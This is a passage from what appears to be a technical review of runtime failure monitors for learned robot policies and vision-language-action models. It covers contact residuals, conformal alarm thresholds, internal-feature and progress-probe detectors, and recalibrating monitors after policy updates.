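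Suppose the gripper presses against the glass with 5 N at 0.6 m from the shoulder joint, producing an external torque of 3 N·m. With K = 50 per second, r reaches 1.9 N·m after 20 milliseconds and 2.6 N·m after 40. By then, most of the commands in a half-second action chunk may not have run yet. The calculation doesn't use the policy, so it remains valid when the weights or the instruction change.

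*TA-VLA* (2025) gives a simpler version for a VLA-controlled arm. At low speed, the measured torque minus the gravity term approximates the contact torque.

These residuals can reveal a force but not whether the contact was intended. Lifting a 400 g mug at the same distance adds 0.4 × 9.81 × 0.6 = 2.4 N·m, almost as much as pressing on the glass. The monitor therefore needs information about which contacts and loads the task requires. The contact is also hard to locate because different combinations of contact location and force can produce similar residuals, as *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) points out.

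Low-cost arms often lack dedicated force sensors, and their friction is hard to model, so *CoPRE* (2026) learns to predict the torque during contact-free motion. If contact has already altered the joint states that such a predictor receives, its prediction can follow the contact torque and shrink the residual, as the fusion filter's estimate followed the drifting GPS. CoPRE reduces this risk by predicting from earlier states and the commanded motion.

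### A known noise level

Learned policies lack the noise formula that lets engineers calculate how often a fusion filter's gate will reject good measurements. Many policies sample their actions from a learned distribution, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these samples can vary greatly from one step to the next. A sudden change of direction is therefore not in itself a sign of failure.

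Engineers set a conformal threshold from past runs instead of the formula. They sort the scores of n successful runs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 19 runs and α = 10%, the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the false-alarm rate is 2/20 = 10%.

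The condition about new runs is easy to violate. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how much a policy's actions differ across several wordings of the same instruction. The typical difference was about twice as large on one set of LIBERO tasks as on another, so a threshold designed to flag 10% of policy calls flagged 39% on a different set.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to make the calibration more robust with a detector that reads a VLA's internal activity. They chose thresholds that met targets for both false alarms and early detection of failures. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of their certified calibration runs, compared with 0–21% for earlier detectors. Despite this improvement, an operator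 could not rely on the stated false-alarm rate for a new task.

Classical gates can also reject too many good readings if the filter's noise figure is wrong. But GPS noise depends mainly on the receiver and its surroundings, so an engineer can often reuse the same figure over many flights. The normal range of a policy's score also depends on the task, the instruction and the weights, so engineers have to recalibrate far more often.

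### An estimate that engineers can inspect

Engineers can compare a fusion filter's position estimate with another sensor's reading, and use the estimate's variance to calculate an escape time or an error bound for a safety filter. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may represent the same position only in its internal activations.

Researchers can recover part of it with a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from that activity. *ProbeAct* (2026) estimates objects' 3D coordinates this way and checks whether the target object moves with the gripper. If the gripper rises while the mug stays on the counter, the grasp has failed, and a barrier-function filter adjusts the arm's next motions. Because the estimate comes from the VLA itself, the robot needs no extra 3D sensor.

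A probe only partly replaces a filter's estimate. It does not automatically provide a variance, and the policy might not base its actions on the position the probe reads. Glare that hides the glass from the policy also hides it from the probe. A separate detector with its own camera would avoid that shared fault, and a monitor could compare the mug's detected position with the point the policy's action chunk is heading for.

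The lack of an explicit model also makes safety filters harder to build. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) points out that barrier functions and similar methods need the system's dynamics and a stated constraint, which human demonstrations usually don't supply. The right constraint can also depend on the setting. For example, spilled water is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

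They build a safe set from the policy's own perception instead. Their software slightly shifts the camera poses in the demonstrations, renders the view from each new pose, and passes the image through the policy's visual encoder, which turns images into numbers. The function h is positive where the goal is in view and the encoder's output resembles its output for the demonstrations. A quadratic programme then keeps the robot within this region. In one set of tests on a real arm, a diffusion policy's success rate rose from 68% to 85%.

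Ahmed and colleagues use "safe" in a narrow sense. They guarantee, under their assumptions, that the policy reaches its own best success rate, but not that the arm avoids a person. They also assume that nothing hides the goal unless it did so in the demonstrations, so a sleeve in front of the mug would break this assumption.

### A controller that stays the same

The stability results for visual servoing apply to a particular control law with a specified gain and method of estimating the interaction matrix. A VLA's behaviour can change after deployment, even when only the wording of its instructions changes. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for one set of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6%.

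Such changes have much less effect on checks that take only the command from the policy. The momentum observer still needs only the arm's model and measurements, and a distance constraint still applies to whatever velocity the policy requests. The coding agents' programs avoid the problem because they change only when someone edits them, and comparing two versions shows exactly which lines differ.

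### Predicting failure from motor commands

A monitor that reads only the commands needs no explicit goal, no prediction of the next image and no access to the policy's neural network. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested how well such monitors predict task failure in 450 simulated episodes with three learned policies.

VQ-BeT builds its motions from a learned set of discrete codes, while Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into smooth motions. Each ran 200 episodes of PushT, a two-dimensional task in which the policy has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The third policy, ACT, predicts action chunks. It controlled two arms with 14 joints in total and had to pass a cube from one to the other, in 50 episodes. Without intervention, VQ-BeT succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, Diffusion Policy in 58% and ACT in 62%.

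Gupta computed several scores from the commands in each episode. A velocity violation is a change between consecutive commands that exceeds a set limit. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when motion is abrupt. The reversal rate is the share of time steps and joints at which the command changes direction. The table gives the AUROC of each score, with 95% intervals in brackets where available.

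| Score | VQ-BeT, PushT | Diffusion Policy, PushT | ACT, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk | 0.88 (0.81–0.94) | 0.41 (0.30–0.54) | 0.69 (0.54–0.84) |
| Direction reversals | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) | 0.79 (0.69–0.88) | 0.91 (0.79–0.99) |
| Stalled steps | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Only direction reversals predicted failure well for all three policies. Jerk was useful for VQ-BeT, whose jumps between codes can produce abrupt motion, but not for Diffusion Policy, which failed with smooth movements. Velocity violations predicted failure no better than guessing for ACT. For Diffusion Policy, episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, perhaps because successful pushes involved larger movements.

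Velocity limits are still useful because they can reduce the force of a collision, even if they do not predict whether the task will succeed. Gupta also ran each policy with software that clipped commands to preset limits. Success rates fell by 1, 2 and 6 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. But the ACT comparison used 50 episodes per condition, which was too few to rule out a drop of 20 points.

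### Why a wrong motion can look normal

Suppose a robot is told to pick up a mug 10 cm to the right of its gripper, and there is a glass 10 cm to the left. A smooth reach to the right and its mirror image to the left have the same speed and jerk, and neither reverses direction. Any score based on these quantities rates them equally, even though the first picks up the mug and the second knocks over the glass. Whether a command is right depends on the scene and the instruction, which the command doesn't contain.

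ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, which Gupta attributes to wrong actions that look physically valid. Imitation learning makes such failures likely because a network trained on smooth human demonstrations can produce an equally smooth motion toward the wrong place.

A reversal monitor detects a different kind of failure, in which the policy wavers between options or keeps retrying. *FailureSpot* (2026) found that recurring failures in VLAs include repeated, ineffective grasp attempts and large movements that make no progress. It also found that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways. A reversal monitor would probably catch an arm that keeps closing its gripper beside the mug and backing off, but miss one that goes straight to the glass and picks it up instead.

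### Limits of the command-level evidence

Gupta, a sole independent author, ran the study entirely in simulation. The three policies are small single-task networks, and Gupta did not test larger VLAs such as OpenVLA or π0. The AUROC values come from only 100, 100 and 50 episodes.

Gupta interprets the jerk results as a gradient from discrete to continuous policies, with ACT in the middle. But only VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy shared a task. ACT had a different task and a different robot, and either difference could explain its position, as Gupta partly acknowledges.

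Gupta computed each score over a whole episode, which is the most serious limit for runtime use. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps and the command reverses in 5% of them. A failed run looks the same for 100 steps, then misses the mug and wavers for another 200 steps, with reversals in 20% of them. The failed run's overall rate is (5 + 40)/300 = 15%, so the score separates the two runs perfectly, even though they were identical at step 100, when a warning could still have helped.

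Failed runs last longer, which can also inflate a score computed over the whole episode. Li and colleagues scored 500 simulated runs by how consistent each action chunk was with the previous one. The AUROC was 1.000 over whole runs but 0.629 over the first five policy calls, with an interval that included 0.5. The second figure is imprecise because only 14 runs failed.

A rate such as Gupta's reversal score does not automatically grow with episode length, so it may be less vulnerable than a total or a maximum. It can still include data from after the failure begins. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that 64–66% of the frames in failed OpenVLA runs come after that point.

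A fairer test would compute reversals over a short moving window and compare runs at the same time step, before the failure begins. *ActProbe* (2026), a later monitor that also uses only actions, is closer to this design. It computes its signals from the latest action chunk and its overlap with the previous one, so the signals are available while the robot is moving.

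## Failure scores for learned policies

Motor commands alone don't show whether an arm is reaching for a mug or a glass, so most failure scores for vision-language-action models (VLAs) rely on other evidence. Some use the policy's internal activity. Others measure how unfamiliar the situation is, how well successive action chunks agree, how far the task has progressed, or the likely effects of the next motion.

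### Internal features

Just before a VLA produces a motion, its final layer holds a long list of numbers called a feature vector. *SAFE* (2025) tests whether these vectors differ between successful and failed runs. In one simulated benchmark, the vectors from failed runs clustered in the same region across different tasks, so a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

At every policy call, the SAFE detector takes the feature vector e and passes it through a small two-layer network g. A sigmoid function σ squeezes the output to a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

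s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Suppose the network outputs 0.1 per call while the mug task goes well and 0.8 once the mug has slipped. After 20 calls, a normal run scores 2.0. If the mug slipped after call 12, the score is 12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.6.

Training requires both successful and failed runs, but each run needs only one label, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Training pushes the total toward 0 at every step of a successful run and toward its maximum, t, at every step of a failed one. It takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond to each policy call. Another version replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier features and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

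In simulation, the running-total version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on held-out tasks, across four combinations of policy and benchmark. The real-robot test used a Franka arm, the VLA π0-FAST and 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. AUROC was 0.87 on the ten training tasks but 0.64 on the three held-out ones, where a failed run scored higher than a successful one only about two times in three. The features of successful and failed runs overlapped more on the real arm than in simulation, perhaps because the 13 tasks failed in more varied ways. Scores based on the VLA's own output probabilities had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.54 on the held-out tasks, which is no better than guessing.

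SAFE's training labels are partly wrong. If the arm grasps the mug properly but drops it on the way, training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two comparisons. The first pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in a successful run by a set margin, without specifying where the peak should be. The second takes the sharpest jump in a failed run's score as the likely start of the failure and pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it.

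The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. On held-out LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.83 and SAFE 0.78. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.91 and 0.97 on held-out tasks from two suites, against 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE. SAFE was slightly better on the cube tasks it had trained on, with 0.99 against 0.97 for Hide-and-Seek.

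### Novelty and uncertainty

Failed runs are hard to collect and can damage equipment, so some monitors learn only from successful ones. In random network distillation, a fixed network with random weights converts each input into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers using data from successful runs. The second network's error is small on familiar inputs and usually larger on unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a novelty score.

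FAIL-Detect, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, compared many failure scores for single-task policies. According to *SAFE*, random network distillation and another novelty score, logpZO, did best. FIPER, a 2025 monitor by Römer and colleagues, combines the novelty of the observation with the uncertainty in the policy's actions.

Novelty is an imperfect sign of failure because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured this effect using π0.5 on six simulated tasks. When the monitors had trained on all six, the AUROC was 0.87 for FIPER's novelty score and 0.90 for logpZO. On held-out tasks, these fell to 0.66 and 0.63. The AUROC of FIPER's action-uncertainty score did not fall (0.79 with training on all six tasks, 0.84 on held-out tasks), possibly because hesitation looks similar across tasks.

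The drop did not recur on the real arm, where logpZO averaged 0.69 in both conditions. But that test had only 20 runs per task, so it is weak evidence that novelty scores transfer.

### Agreement between action chunks

Sentinel, a 2024 monitor also described in a chapter of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive action chunks. Suppose each chunk contains 16 commands and the robot executes eight before it calls the policy again. The last eight commands of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so a large difference between them means that the policy's planned actions have changed.

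Because many policies choose their motions partly at random, Sentinel samples many versions of each chunk and compares the two sets. One way to do this is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are samples from the old chunk, b and b′ are samples from the new one, and k is a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical motions and is close to 0 for very different ones.

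Suppose the arm can pass the glass on the left or the right, and the two routes have a similarity of 0. If every old sample goes left and every new one goes right, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If both sets are split evenly between left and right, each mean similarity is 0.5 and MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. In this second case, comparing only one sample from each chunk would show a change of route half the time, even though the policy's probability of choosing each route had not changed.

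The test needs only successful runs, which it uses to set the alarm threshold. Its drawback is the computation that sampling requires. The original version drew 256 samples per call, which is practical for a small diffusion policy but not for a large VLA. *SAFE* used ten samples in its simulated tests, which still made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

The results depended heavily on the policy. On held-out LIBERO tasks, the test had an AUROC of 0.85 with π0-FAST, the best of any score compared, but only 0.48 with π0. π0-FAST usually fails on LIBERO by making unstable movements, which this test can detect. A version with one sample per call was fast enough for the real Franka arm, but its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.38, worse than guessing.

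An arm that freezes or reaches steadily for the wrong object produces action chunks that agree with each other. To catch such failures, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

### Progress toward the goal

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate progress from the VLA's internal activity instead of asking a separate model. They begin with successful demonstrations and label each moment with the share of the run that remains:

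ζ = 1 − t/T

Here t is the elapsed time and T is the length of that demonstration, so the labels require no human work. A 10-second demonstration has a label of 1 at the start, 0.5 after five seconds and 0 at the end. The software passes the demonstrations through the VLA, records the activations z at one layer, and fits a linear formula called the progress probe, ζ̂ = w·z + b, to predict the label.

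During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain at that time:

score = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of the successful demonstrations. Suppose μ is 10 seconds and the mug slips. After six seconds, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe still reads 0.7, the score is 0.3. A run that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and raises no alarm.

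In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe to 300 successful runs and tested it on 600 others, half of which were failures. Its AUROC was 0.91, or 0.90 on held-out tasks. SAFE, which also trained on 300 failed runs, reached 0.93 and 0.90 on the same test runs. A fine-tuned version of Robometer, the reward model that confused wrong-object failures with successes, reached 0.92. Robometer took about 550 milliseconds per evaluation, and the probe took 0.026 milliseconds.

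Training on robot actions seems to make the robot's progress easier to read from the model's activations. On successful runs, the probe explained 83% of the variation in progress when it used π0.5's activations, compared with 69% when it used activations from the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built.

The real-robot test used a Franka arm on six tasks, with 360 demonstrations for fitting and 120 runs for testing. A person marked when each failure began, and AUROC measured how well each score separated moments after that point from normal moments. The published average AUROC is 0.78 for the probe, 0.73 for SAFE and 0.69 for logpZO. However, the simple mean of the six task results is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so the ranking of these two depends on the averaging method.

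Scores varied even more between individual tasks. The probe scored 0.87 at stacking blocks but 0.26 at pouring coffee beans without spilling them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. But the probe scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs when it was trained only on other tasks, so the result for this task is unstable.

### Monitors that judge the scene

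A monitor can also judge progress from camera images, without access to the policy. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained a monitor on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels. They then added up to 100 episodes with each moment labelled for the current phase, any failure and task completion. The monitor takes the instruction and recent images, and outputs the current phase (such as pick, handover or place) and the probabilities of failure and completion.

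In 40 real trials of packing reels with two arms, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recovery in these trials or in 40 simulated ones, although with only 80 trials the true rate could still be nearly 4% per trial. Recognising failures took more labelled data than recognising phases. On a separate set of recordings, increasing the labelled episodes from 52 to 100 raised phase accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.6%, but raised average precision for failures from 46% to 72%. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold becomes more sensitive.

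Vision-language models can judge a wider range of tasks. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model the name of a subtask, such as "grasp the mug", and images from before and after the attempt. The model writes out its reasoning before classifying the subtask as a success or failure. Much of its training data consists of recordings of successful attempts that software turned into examples of failure, for instance by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the images.

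Guardian classified 86%, 77% and 85% of subtasks correctly on three real-world datasets it had not trained on, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Guardian needs an image from after the attempt, so it cannot prevent a missed grasp, but it can keep the robot from carrying an empty gripper to the table.

Park and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind about every frame of runs on LIBERO. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 1 millisecond and 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. They counted a run as failed if the model judged any single frame to be a failure, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame could misclassify many successful runs. If each of 100 frames had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would be counted as failed.

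### Predicted consequences

A gripper can be in a good position beside a glass even when the next action chunk would push the glass over. To catch this, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores the predicted result of a chunk before the robot carries it out.

ReAP first trains an image-based detector on successful and failed runs. The detector compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers z and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. Another network takes z and the proposed commands and predicts what z will be after the robot executes them. The detector converts this predicted z into a future risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk exceeds its threshold.

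Liu and colleagues checked that the predictions depend on the commands. When they replaced each proposed chunk of commands with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. In real-world tests with π0.5, the complete monitor reached 0.71 at folding cloth (SAFE reached 0.69), 0.90 at stacking plates (SAFE 0.89) and 0.80 at picking up cubes (SAFE 0.68). The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call.

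Foresight, another 2026 monitor that Liu and colleagues cite, also takes the proposed actions into account. It detects failures from the features of a world model.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors set their alarms with conformal thresholds. For a target false-alarm rate of 10% and 19 successful calibration runs, for example, the threshold is the 18th smallest peak score. The 10% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With a given set of 19 runs, there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%. With 199 runs, where the threshold is the 180th smallest peak score, that chance is negligible.

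A single threshold works badly for a score that rises during normal runs, as SAFE's running total does. If the threshold is high enough for the end of a good run, it will miss most failures near the start. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes with time:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the typical score of successful runs at that time, and h_t is an allowance for normal variation. An engineer can fix the shape of h_t in advance and find each calibration run's largest rise above μ_t, relative to that shape. The 18th smallest of the 19 results sets the height of h_t. The 10% limit applies to the whole run, not to each time step separately.

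All of this assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. *SAFE* set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to held-out tasks, and the false-alarm rate exceeded its target on three of five benchmarks. Engineers need new calibration runs when the task changes, unless the monitor keeps learning during use.

Combining two alarms also weakens the limit. ReAP sets separate thresholds for current and future risk. If each allows 10% false alarms, the pair can produce up to 20%. Liu and colleagues don't list false-alarm rates in their main results, but their other figures determine them. They report a time-weighted accuracy B, which is the average of 1 − D and the share of successful runs without an alarm. D is the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a fraction of the run, with missed failures counted as 1. So

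share of successful runs without an alarm = 2B − (1 − D)

For ReAP with OpenVLA, B is 0.701 and D is 0.326. The share of successful runs without a false alarm is 1.402 − 0.674 = 0.73, so ReAP raised false alarms on about 27% of them. The targets in these tests averaged 15%. With π0, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### Why a stopwatch looks like a good detector

In Jadhav and colleagues' LIBERO test, elapsed time alone looked like a good failure detector because failed runs lasted until the time limit. More sophisticated scores can also depend on elapsed time. For example, if SAFE's network outputs a harmless 0.1 at every call, the running total is 5 after 50 calls and 10 after 100. *SAFE* avoids this problem in LIBERO by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. On the real Franka, successful and failed runs of a task lasted equally long.

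The progress probe's score includes elapsed time. If a failed run lasts twice as long as the average success, its score ends at 0 − (1 − 2) = 1 even if the probe outputs 0, which means the task is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not mention cutting runs to equal length, so run length may account for part of the probe's AUROC. The elapsed-time term could also cause false alarms in use. If the arm pauses for ten seconds while a person reaches across the counter, the score rises during the pause.

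Cutting the runs also has a drawback. Suppose the shortest successful run takes 100 steps and another run drops the mug at step 150. After the cut, that run still counts as a failure, but nothing goes wrong in the 100 steps that are kept. A monitor that would have caught the drop as soon as it happened gets no credit for it. A fairer comparison would report how many failures each monitor had caught by various points in the run, with every monitor set to the same false-alarm rate.

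### Detecting, predicting and recovering in time

Suppose the mug slips out of the gripper four seconds into a run. A monitor that raises an alarm at 4.3 seconds has detected the failure, and one that raises it at 3.8 seconds has predicted it. But if the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the alarm at 3.8 seconds comes too late to prevent the slip.

Late detection can be enough when the robot can try again, as after a missed grasp, but not when the failure does permanent damage, such as breaking a glass. In the reel-packing trials by Ajith and colleagues, the robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures that RoboMonitor detected, although each judgement took about 0.2 seconds.

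Bhardwaj and colleagues set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured how the share of failures caught grew during a simulated run.

| Monitor | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

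The running-total version of SAFE caught the most failures by the end but the fewest by the halfway point. Ranking the monitors by final results would therefore favour the one least useful for early intervention. The table does not show which alarms came before the failure, since some runs go wrong earlier than others.

*SAFE* compares its alarms with when a human viewer would have taken control, to separate prediction from detection. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of the failures just after the first time step. An alarm that early may reflect a task or starting layout that is difficult for the policy rather than a detected mistake, but it could still be a reason not to start the run.

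The human labels are also uncertain. If an arm misses the same grasp five times, it is unclear when the attempt failed. Some runs looked fine to the viewer until time ran out, and no monitor could be expected to detect those failures early.

A score can also identify failures in hindsight and still be nearly useless as a warning, as Li and colleagues' chunk-consistency score was. But early alarms are easy to produce if false ones don't matter. When Liu and colleagues tested π0 on LIBERO, an uncertainty score called Diff-DAgger gave the earliest alarms, on average 16% of the way through a failed run. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.454, so the share of successful runs without an alarm was 2 × 0.454 − 0.837 = 0.07, and the other 93% had false alarms.

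This trade-off is less extreme for OpenVLA. By the same arithmetic, FIPER caught about 69% of failures and raised false alarms on 7% of successful runs, but its alarms came on average 73% of the way through the run. ReAP caught about 81% of failures, and its alarms came 17% of the way through, but it raised false alarms on 27% of successful runs.

If these rates held for a robot that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, FIPER would catch about seven of the ten failures and interrupt six successful runs. ReAP would catch eight failures, much earlier, but interrupt 24 successful runs. That many interruptions may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the arm for a second, but probably not if a person has to restart it.

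## Monitoring a policy that changes after deployment

Many developers now keep training a robot's policy after deployment, using data from the robots that run it. The monitor's training data can then soon be out of date, because it describes an earlier version of the policy.

### How robots improve on the job

In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) retrain a VLA in rounds with a method called RECAP. Robots run the current policy, and people label each run as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The developers then train a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. If that estimate falls from 60 steps to 40 while the robot executes 10 actions, those actions gained 10 steps. The software labels actions as good when the gain exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy trains on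 both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, and in use it always receives the "good" label.

One round of policy updates took 300 runs for shirt folding and 960 for box assembly. On a version of the shirt task that the earlier policy often failed, for instance by leaving the collar face down, two rounds of 600 runs raised the success rate to 97%. A monitor trained to recognise face-down collars would then have little left to detect. Updates don't always help immediately. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, before a roughly twofold improvement after the second.

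*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy far more often. Sixteen two-armed robots share one policy for eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and making tea. A central computer trains on their runs and sends out new weights every 50 training steps, and each robot loads the latest version between runs. Two consecutive runs on the same robot can therefore use different policies. In four hours, the average task score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports shared learning with fleets of up to 96 robots.

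During deployment, Wang and colleagues change only the part of the network that generates motion and leave the part that processes images and language fixed. A monitor that reads the fixed part still receives the same features for the same image, but its score can become wrong because the policy now acts differently on those features. For example, if the arm has learned to recover from a crooked grasp, the features of a crooked grasp no longer predict failure.

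A value function is a kind of failure monitor, and Amin and colleagues retrain theirs in every round, so it stays current as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues keep their value networks on the central computer and send the robots only the policy, so the arms have no value estimates on board. A monitor built on these networks would also share faults with the policy, because their training steers the policy toward actions that one of the networks, the critic, rates highly. If the critic overrates a path that brushes the glass, the policy will learn that path, and a monitor that relies on the critic will raise no alarm.

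### Lost calibration and lost ranking

A monitor loses calibration if a policy update shifts the scores of successful runs enough that the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. It loses its ability to rank runs if failed runs no longer tend to score higher than successful ones. In the earlier table of invented mug runs, a new threshold could restore calibration but not ranking.

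Lost ranking needs a different repair. Suppose a monitor for the mug task reads two internal features of the policy, A and B. With the old policy, A was high in failed runs, so the monitor uses A as its score and ignores B. After an update, four runs look like this:

| Run | Feature A (the score) | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Success | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0.7 |

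There are four ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run scores higher in two of them, so the AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold that catches a failure also raises a false alarm on the second success, because that run has the highest score. Moving the threshold changes how many runs score above it, but not the order of their scores.

Feature B still separates the runs perfectly. The monitor could recover without any new features by giving B the weight that A used to have, but finding the right weights requires the outcomes of runs with the new policy.

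An update can also make alarms less useful even if the monitor's ranking and calibration stay intact. In the earlier example of a robot that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, nine of the monitor's 15 alarms were false. If the policy improves to 95 successes and the monitor's error rates stay the same, it will average 9.5 false alarms and three correct ones per 100 runs. The operator may then want a lower false-alarm target.

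### Refitting the last layer after every run

Jadhav and colleagues designed Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF) to correct ranking during use. Before deployment, they train a small network to predict failure from the VLA's internal activity and the fraction of the time limit that has passed, then freeze all but its last layer. At each policy call, the frozen layers produce a list z of 130 numbers, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, θ·z.

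When the run ends, the monitor receives its outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The software then chooses the weights θ that minimise

sum over past runs of [ρ^age × average of (y − θ·z)²] + a‖θ − θ̄‖²

The average covers all policy calls in a run, so a long failed run counts no more than a short successful one. The factor ρ gradually reduces the influence of old runs, which halves after about 690 runs at the chosen value of 0.999. The last term pulls θ toward the original weights θ̄ with strength a, which Jadhav and colleagues call the anchor. A very small additional term keeps the calculation stable.

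A simplified case shows what the anchor does. If z were a single number that always equals 1, θ would just be a predicted failure rate. Suppose the original prediction is 0.2, and six of the first ten runs after an update fail. With a = 10, the new prediction is

(6 + 10 × 0.2) / (10 + 10) = 0.40

The anchor therefore counts as much as ten runs at the old failure rate. After 40 runs with 24 failures, the prediction is 0.52, close to the observed 0.6. With a = 100, the prediction would have reached only 0.24 after the first ten runs. A strong anchor keeps a few unlucky outcomes from shifting the prediction much, but it also slows the response to a real change.

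The software needs only running sums, not the old recordings. Scoring takes about 2 milliseconds per policy call on one processor core of a small robot computer. Retraining on all stored runs took up to 13.8 seconds on the same hardware.

Jadhav and colleagues first tried training the whole network after deployment. Its hidden weights changed by only 0.2–2.8% over a long series of runs, and it never ranked failures clearly better than a frozen monitor. Resetting the last layer to its original weights at every change of conditions made the ranking worse, even when the resets were timed exactly to the changes. Some of what the monitor had learned under earlier conditions evidently remained useful.

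### A threshold that moves only after successes

The new weights change the scores, so the alarm threshold τ has to move too. After each successful run, SFF applies an adaptive conformal rule:

τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α)

M is the highest score of the run, and 1[M > τ] equals 1 if the run set off the alarm and 0 otherwise. The target false-alarm rate α is 0.1 and the step size η is 0.05. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes without an alarm for each false alarm, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

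Applying the same rule after failures too would push the alarm rate toward 10% of all runs. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail and the monitor scores every failure above every success. The rule would then allow about ten alarms, all on failures, and the monitor would miss the other 30. The false-alarm rate would be zero, far below its target, because each correct alarm would raise the threshold just as a false alarm does. In one simulated suite, the monitor flagged 29% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% when the rule was applied after every run. With updates only after successes, it flagged 94% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

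The rule comes with a guarantee that does not require new runs to resemble old ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate over N successes differs from its target by at most

(1 + η) / (ηN) = 21/N

After 100 successes, the guarantee permits a false-alarm rate as high as 31%, so it is weak early on. After 1,000, the limit is about 12%. But the limit applies to the total since the start, not to each condition. If a monitor has raised 100 false alarms in 1,000 successes, and a policy update then causes a false alarm in each of the next 20 successes, the total is 120 in 1,020, or 11.8%, which is still within the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches.

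### Drift in simulation

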